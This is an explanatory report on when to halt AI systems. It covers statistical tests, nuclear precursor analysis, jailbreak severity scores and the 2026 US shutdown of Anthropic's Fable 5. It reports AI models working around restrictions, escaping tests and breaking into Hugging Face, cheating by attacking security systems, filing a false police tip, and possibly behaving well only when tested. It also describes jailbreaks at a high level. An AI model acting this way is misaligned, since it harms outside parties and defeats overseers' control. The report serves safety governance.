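Suppose that a dangerous model sets off an alert in 20% of tests and a harmless one in 5%. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the test results are if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. Each alert multiplies this ratio by 4 (0.20 / 0.05), and each quiet test multiplies it by about 0.84 (0.80 / 0.95). A company that accepts a 5% chance of halting a harmless model but only a 1% chance of clearing a dangerous one should halt the model at a ratio of 19.8 and clear it at about 0.01. Three alerts in a row are enough to halt the model, but clearing it takes 27 quiet tests in a row, partly because the company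 accepts a smaller chance of clearing a dangerous model. The timing of alerts also matters. Three alerts in the first seven tests bring the ratio to 32, which is high enough to halt the model, while three spread over twenty tests leave it at 3.4, which is too low to halt the model and too high to clear it.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In this example, the sequential test typically needs about 25 observations to stop a dangerous model and just under 50 to clear a harmless one. A test with a length fixed in advance would need 76 in either case.

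A 5% false-alarm rate means that the company halts 5% of harmless models, but most of its halts could still be mistakes. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, the company will halt about five harmless models for each dangerous one it stops. Wald's rule also requires someone to know how often a dangerous model would trigger an alert, which is difficult to learn without a dangerous model to test. The rule doesn't account for harm during testing either, and 25 tests may be fast enough if each takes a minute but too slow if they run once a day.

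### How little a clean record proves

When tests keep finding nothing, the rule of three gives the amount of danger that could remain. If harm has the same chance, p, in every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

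(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 harmless tests, the true rate of harm could still be 3 in 1,000. Supporting the claim that the payment network described earlier fails only once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years without a failure. More tests help less than they seem to, because popular AI systems run so often. After a million harmless test conversations, the true rate could still be 3 per million, which would mean 3,000 harmful conversations a month for a service that handled a billion a month. If a single failure could cost $100 billion, the expected harm after a million harmless trials could still be $300,000 for each further trial.

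Nobody can run enough trials to rule out a rare catastrophe, and one failure may be too many.

The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, but attacks on AI systems rarely are, because attackers learn from their failures. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that testers had made 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defensive methods by January 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different forbidden requests. The rule of three would put the success rate per attempt at no more than about 1 in 66,000. In February the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack, and when it tested Fable 5 before release, it had a working jailbreak for simple conversations within hours. Fable 5's defences may have differed from the ones in the January test, and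 that jailbreak may not have been universal. Still, the figure of 1 in 66,000 could only describe the attacks that people were trying in January.

A new version, a new tool or a new group of users can make an AI system's past record irrelevant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that severe hidden misalignment, meaning undesirable goals or behaviour that its tests have not revealed, is unlikely in newer ones. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may detect tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, repeating the tests adds little evidence about how it will behave outside them.

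### How nuclear regulators turn near misses into probabilities

Core damage at a nuclear plant is also too rare for its probability to be estimated by counting cases, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates it from smaller failures. In 1978 a review committee urged the NRC to analyse events that might have led to an accident. The NRC set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

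The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the process. Plant operators must report certain events, and reviewers check each report against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. They set aside about 85% of the reports. For most of the events that need a full study, analysts enter whatever failed into a computer model of that plant and calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail as well. They also consider whether the crew could have repaired the fault or worked around it. The plant's operator gets 30 days to comment on any event that passes the threshold.

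If an event has already disturbed the plant, the result is a conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event of this kind would go on to damage the reactor core. Imagine a plant that loses outside power. Each of its two emergency generators has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and if both fail, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the crew will not restore power in time:

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 50,000

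If one generator was already disassembled for maintenance, the probability is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. In either case, the power might come back without anyone being hurt, but the missing generator made core damage fifty times more likely.

Sometimes equipment breaks but is repaired before it is needed. Analysts then calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. If a broken pump raised the annual probability from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 and stayed broken for three months, the increase is a quarter of 2 in 100,000, or 5 in a million.

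The NRC grades failings by plant operators on the same scale, in its Significance Determination Process. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives these bands:

| Colour | Probability of core damage, or increase in it | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
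| Red | 1 in 10,000 or more | High |

The broken pump would be rated white. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage is at least 1 in a million, though the threshold is higher for some shutdowns. If the chance is at least 1 in 1,000, the event is a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a damaged reactor lid, reached 6 in 1,000.

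Few events come close to that. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 165 event reports and ten precursors for 2024. Over the previous decade there were 74 precursors, and two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk, so a count of near misses alone would have been a poor measure of the danger. The count can still show where a weakness lies. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in three years, equal to the highest number in the programme's history.

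These figures are less exact than they look. Most of the plant models leave out internal fires or floods, for instance, so analysts have to allow for those separately. A careful analysis also takes time. The NRC makes a quicker assessment within several days of an event to decide how closely to inspect a plant. Anyone considering shutting down an AI system early would probably have to rely on a similarly quick assessment.

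The same calculation for an AI incident is easy to write down. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment. It has a 30% chance of finding a working password, then a 50% chance of going unnoticed for a day, then a 2% chance of reaching a system where it could do $10 billion of damage. Multiplying these chances gives a 0.3% probability of that damage, so the expected harm is $30 million.

These percentages are guesses, whereas engineers can measure how often a diesel generator fails by starting it repeatedly. The steps are also connected, because an agent skilled enough to find the password is probably better than average at avoiding notice. If the chances of the later steps were 80% and 20% for such an agent, the probability of the damage would be 4.8%, sixteen times the first estimate.

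### Sorting AI incidents without probabilities

For AI, the closest equivalents to the NRC's programme are checklists and severity scores. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident calls for an international response:

1. Did AI help to cause it?
2. Does an existing exclusion, such as one for military uses, put it out of scope?
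3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or loss of control by the developer? If so, escalate at once, even if no harm has followed.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
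7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The team then applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation: a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude, mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian-linked disinformation operations. Two more led to an alert, which means sharing information or offering support. In one, researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work.

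The three discarded cases were an alleged plot to make ricin, military targeting systems, and a company's alleged failure to warn the police about a user who later carried out a school shooting. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved in the ricin case. Discarding it makes sense for establishing what AI has already done, but less sense for estimating danger, since even a 20% chance that AI had helped would matter to the estimate.

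Gomez and colleagues found that the criteria worked well for sudden, serious events with a clear link to AI, but they were more interested in the gaps in current rules. Many rules apply only after harm is confirmed, although a developer may see someone steal a model's weights and never learn what the thief did with them. Rules applied to one incident at a time can also miss damage that builds up. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and the team thought each image might rate as only minor or moderate on its own. Other rules depend on legal ideas, such as an infringement of fundamental rights, that nobody has defined in terms a developer could measure.

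Ongoing harm is even harder to capture in an incident report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that counts the existence of such users would always be active, and one that doesn't would never be activated by this harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for unusual changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. That would require knowing the normal rate, and AI developers, who have the least incentive to report a problem, hold most of the data.

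The test covered only ten cases, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. It also included no sample of ordinary, harmless events, so it gives little idea of how many false alarms the criteria would produce.

### Scoring a bypassed safeguard

In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed a four-part score, which the company had started to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Four days earlier, CNAS had published its own four-part scale.

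| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's name | CNAS's name |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what an attacker could already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different tasks does it work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How easily can others get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | (none) |
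| Does it still work in long conversations and agents' tasks? | (none) | Depth |

Anthropic soon published a fuller draft, which adds up the four scores and converts the total to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities is CJS-0, however famous it is. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

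The draft uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, to show how the baseline matters. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored highly. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer today would score zero. This is a sound way to measure added harm, and it requires assessors to test rival models too. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the June report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them.

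The score does not give a probability, so a CJS-3 cannot go into the break-even formula. Adding up its parts can also give a weak, widely known jailbreak the same total as a powerful one known only to a single team. A software patch might be enough for the weak one, but the powerful one might justify taking a model offline before the method leaks.

Anthropic's June proposal also includes no score at which the company would withdraw a model before an attack happens. The company promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, but its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

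CNAS wants US agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry, so that developers aren't evaluating their own products. If the agencies also recorded which jailbreaks were later used in real attacks, they could estimate how often jailbreaks at each severity level lead to harm. These estimates would begin to supply the missing probabilities, at least for the less severe levels.

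## What happened when AI systems were halted before harm in 2026?

In June 2026, US officials took about a day to decide that a jailbreak had made two of Anthropic's models a threat to national security, and their order led Anthropic to switch off both models worldwide. Nobody had reported an attack, and the officials had no agreed severity score to consult. This is the clearest case so far of a government forcing a shutdown before harm occurred.

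### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 was for everyone, and its classifiers passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

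Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past some of its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including those from other companies. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

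On Friday 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the demand came by phone at 1 p.m., with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everybody, including the many users the order did not cover.

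Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs an export licence. It takes effect at once, without public consultation or published evidence. Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export regulation allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

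It is less certain whether the letter was lawful. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis plausible, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called one likely reading of the rules "a considerable stretch".

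### What officials had seen

The known evidence was Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it described Fable 5 identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. The government published neither the report nor any analysis of its own when it acted. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Harvard Law Review pointed out that Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

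On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent him a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Liccardo. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order, the evidentiary threshold the department had applied and the criteria for lifting the restriction. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability.

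Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave a House committee a partial answer in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the dangers of letting the model spread. He added that such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that the letter had not needed review by other departments.

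Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the original safeguards can't have been the whole problem. Officials might still have thought the safeguards were too weak for a model this capable, but that would be a judgement about the size of the harm, which they never published.

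### Two accounts of the same Friday

Officials were most concerned about what the underlying model could do. Anthropic had limited access to the first version of Mythos in April because of its hacking ability, and Fable 5 was the same kind of model behind filters. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", in a post that Rozenshtein quotes. Lutnick's letter expressed fear that the models would help military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

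Anthropic's own publicity made this view easier to hold. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," the government will eventually believe you.

Officials also distrusted Anthropic. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the organisation, a telecoms company, without needing threats. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". Sacks claimed, according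 to Tom's Hardware, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On either account, Anthropic did not take Fable 5 down when officials first asked.

Anthropic made its case that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that holding the whole industry to the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now. But it accepted that the government should be able to block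 unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

Neither Anthropic nor the government is a neutral source. Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to play down the danger. The government was in a long dispute with the company over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, spoke to technical staff involved and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed his open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown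 rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Fox Business gave a much more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic believed that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and a narrow one. In late July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear what the technical details were and whether anyone independent had checked them.

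### Why the dispute turned on added harm

Nobody denied that a jailbreak existed. The disagreement was about how much added harm it made possible.

To measure the added harm, Anthropic gave the same work to other models. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. An attacker shut out of Fable 5 could therefore have got the same help elsewhere, so the added harm from what Amazon's researchers obtained was close to zero. Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests itself, but Amazon and the government both had the report and could repeat the tests, so a false result would have been easy to expose.

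Officials feared a larger harm, that someone would get past the filters and use abilities that only Mythos had. They told Axios that other models were not a threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, the vulnerabilities in the report mattered less than the gap in the filters.

The two sides could therefore agree about everything in Amazon's report and still reach opposite decisions. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the 18 days of controls cost users and Anthropic $400 million, and that a halt averts 80% of the harm. If the jailbreak adds $10 million of harm, because other models offer the same help, the halt isn't worth its cost even if misuse is certain. If misuse would instead lead to $20 billion of damage from Mythos-level attacks, the halt is worth its cost when the probability of misuse is above 2.5%.

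A narrow jailbreak should probably not raise the estimated chance of a serious one by much. Testers expect to find narrow jailbreaks in any new model, and before Fable 5's release the UK AI Security Institute had found one within hours. If testers find them in strong and weak safeguards alike, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and finding one should barely change the estimate. A jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of attacks would have been much stronger evidence, but Anthropic said that no tester had found one. In the officials' favour, Amazon's team found its jailbreak within two days of the launch, and several companies raised concerns at once. Anthropic itself thought it likely that someone would eventually find a broad jailbreak.

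Whether Anthropic was right to warn about all new releases depends on the rule officials had in mind. If any jailbreak justified a halt, the company was right, since every model has them. If the rule applied only to models at or above Mythos's level, in June it covered almost only Anthropic's products, but it would cover more as rivals caught up. An official told Axios that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

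### How the models came back, and what users lost

The same day, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. This covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed off, so Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the danger depends on who is using a model as well as on what it can do. It also suggests that cutting off only untrusted users would have been enough from the start, if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart from trusted ones.

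On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

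A classifier that targets one bypass technique can't rule out others. According to press accounts in mid-June, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they later accepted a good repair and closer cooperation. If they had applied their 30 June standard earlier, Fable 5 might have stayed online while Anthropic worked on the repair.

Anthropic warned that the new classifier would produce more false positives, flagging harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably innocent. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic did not say how large the increase would be, but if a service handled 10 million sessions a day, each extra percentage point would affect 100,000 of them. The added false positives affect security staff, among others. Some of them had already complained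 that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

Precautions of this kind can disrupt legitimate use, and a company can relax them later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update to a separate set of filters cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The company evidently thought most of those interruptions had been unnecessary.

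The halt also caused harm that no classifier could undo. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued the government and told the court that losing Fable 5 was making its business less viable. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did, while attackers could still use other models. If enough flaws went unrepaired as a result, the halt could have led to more successful attacks.

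Rasser would match the response to the problem found, using a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak and an emergency order for an acute threat. For example, Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until the repair was ready. That would have disrupted users far less than a full shutdown, but it would have relied on a filter to recognise those requests, and officials doubted that the filters were reliable.

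### Waymo, and whether a halt can raise expected harm

Whether a halt makes people less safe is easier to examine with driverless cars, because crashes can be counted. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because of incidents that included entering construction zones. Waymo says none of these incidents caused a collision or injury. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

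Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.18, which is 82% fewer. If Waymo would have driven a million freeway miles in a week and human drivers now cover all of them, the halt adds 0.82 injury crashes. If people skip half of those miles, it adds 0.32.

This has to be weighed against the danger to road crews. If a car that drove into a work crew did as much harm as 20 ordinary injury crashes, the halt would reduce expected harm only if the chance of such an accident was above about 4% a week, or 1.6% if half the journeys were no longer made. Nobody has measured that chance, so we don't know whether the halt raised or lowered expected harm.

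The lack of injuries in the construction zones doesn't show that the risk was low, since even ten entries without an injury would be compatible with a 26% chance of injury each time. The 82% figure doesn't resolve the state's concern either. It comes from the company and averages all its driving, much of it probably on city streets, so freeways may be different. A fleet can also be very safe on average and still have one dangerous fault. Every car runs much the same software, so the mistake that sent one into a closure could send others into the next.

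California dealt with this fairly well by stopping only the freeway trips. A week after the order, Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A ban limited to freeways with active roadworks might have lost fewer safe miles, but Waymo would have needed a reliable map of closures. Its cars had also already entered closures, which gave officials reason to doubt that they could stay out.

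The comparison of expected harms can also change during a halt. Each week without freeway service adds any crashes that substitute drivers cause. The threat to road crews remains until Waymo has a working repair. By the end of November, the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

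### What developers tolerated in their own tests

AI companies have also faced these decisions in their own laboratories, where a halt is usually much less disruptive. OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. Rep. Lieu's office wrote in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that the models roamed the internet for four days and also targeted a customer of another AI company.

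Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Although Anthropic judged the impact minimal, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations that month. This was its largest halt of its own testing, as its July halt had covered only cybersecurity tests.

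The table lists these decisions alongside the two made by governments. None of the decision-makers published a probability, so the last column is an inference from what they did.

| Decision | Evidence at the time | What stopped | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, 12 June | A report of a jailbreak, with no known attack | Two models, for all users | A small chance of very large harm |
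| OpenAI, 27 June | Agents moving through its own network | Nothing | Stronger signs of danger than this |
| OpenAI, July | A break-in at another company | Its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools online | Harm that had already happened |
| Anthropic, October | Unintended actions with little effect | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | Minor incidents that could recur |
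| California, 11 November | Repeated dangerous manoeuvres, with no reported injury | Driverless freeway trips | A visible hazard, whatever the average safety record |

The two June decisions are hard to defend together, because the government's halt was more expensive than the one OpenAI declined and rested on weaker evidence. The government shut down a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, on evidence that experts thought unremarkable. Fifteen days later, OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving and could have stopped a single test. If a day's pause had cost $1 million and prevented a $100 million breach, a 1% chance of the breach would have justified it.

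OpenAI's staff were judging a danger mainly to others, and they may not have realised that anyone outside the company was at risk. The 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted afterwards makes that kind of mistake less likely, because whoever wants to continue must justify doing so.

Anthropic's threshold for stopping in October was lower, but a low threshold helps only if someone notices incidents in time, and Anthropic's detection was still slow. In July, one of its models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

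Suspending internet access protects outsiders from Anthropic's tests, but it may also leave the company with less reliable evidence about how its models behave once they are back online. A model may recognise a test more easily when the internet is simulated.

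## How much risk do AI companies and researchers call too much?

None of the companies and officials who halted AI systems in 2026 published what probability of harm they considered too high. The companies' safety policies don't contain such a figure either. Most list abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take if a model has them.

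### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act places stricter duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A capability threshold is something a model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself, stated as a probability and a size. It might forbid a model from adding more than one percentage point to the annual chance of a $1 billion cyberattack.

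Developers can forecast compute before training begins, so it is a convenient way to pick out models for closer inspection. But it is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. They prefer risk thresholds in principle, although these depend on probability estimates that are still highly unreliable. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because developers can test for capabilities, which are more closely related to harm than compute is.

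Much of a model's risk depends on things other than its capability, including how many people want to misuse it, how well its safeguards work and how it behaves when nobody is misusing it. OpenAI had not rated the models that broke into Hugging Face as Critical, its highest level of hacking ability. Astra, which did reach that level, had no part in the breach. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company later gave Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This suggests that Astra was less likely to misbehave, even though it was more capable. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a model may avoid cheating only because it recognises that it is being tested.

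Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk to set the capability threshold. A regulator would choose an acceptable level of risk, model the steps by which an AI system could lead to harm, and work out which capability would push the risk above that level.

Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. If the regulator allows a model to add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance of an attack, the model may add at most 1 in 20,000 to each group's chance, which makes success six times as likely as before. If there are 200 such groups, the model may make each group's success at most one and a half times as likely. A model that tripled each group's chance would therefore be allowed if the regulator counted 20 groups but forbidden if it counted 200.

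### Limits borrowed from aircraft and reactors

Some industries outside AI set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000.

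These figures don't transfer easily to AI, partly because someone has to decide what corresponds to a flight or a plant. A chatbot service with a million sessions running at any time accumulates a billion session-hours in about six weeks. The aviation limit would allow a catastrophe about every six weeks if it applied to each session-hour, but only one in about 114,000 years if it applied to each hour that the whole service runs. The size of the harm matters too. The payment network described earlier, which has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $100 billion failure, would be exactly at the British limit for a risk of death, even though its failure could damage a whole economy.

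In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman and colleagues proposed limits for eight kinds of AI risk, ranging from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination. They aimed for thresholds that were "good, not perfect" because data on fast-improving models are scarce.

Companies have been more willing to define the size of a harm than its probability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gives no figure for an acceptable probability. Suppose a harm would cost $200 billion, and a $400 million halt would avert 80% of that loss. The halt would break even if the harm had a 0.25% chance of happening. An executive who considered 1% sufficiently small could follow the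 framework and still leave the model running, even though the halt would avert an expected loss of $1.6 billion.

### What 166 experts thought

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed specialists about such limits for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

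| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Most respondents thought a company should tell the public when a model crosses a threshold, but they disagreed about what else it should do. One of the most divisive statements was that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development. More than a fifth of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it, and nearly a third were neutral about whether thresholds should be numerical.

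Private-sector respondents were less supportive of outside checks. Their average response was 0.5 on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. They also slightly disagreed with basing capability thresholds on risk, the method that Koessler and colleagues recommend, while others tended to support it. The private-sector group was at most a few dozen people, so its averages are rough. Respondents were also never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made support for them look stronger than it was. Everyone answered before the shutdowns and break-ins of 2026.

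### Conditions for release, but rarely for withdrawal

Company frameworks mostly deal with what must happen before a release. They have much less to do with models that people are already using.

| Framework | What triggers action | Required response | Point at which a model in use must be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, commit serious sabotage or automate AI research | Safeguards and published risk analysis, with delays in two defined situations | None |
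| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None among the responses listed for each threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, hacking and manipulation | Review of the safety argument before release | None |
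| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Risk that is unacceptable under criteria the company has set | No further development, sale or use until the risk is acceptable | When the risk becomes unacceptable, if withdrawal is necessary |

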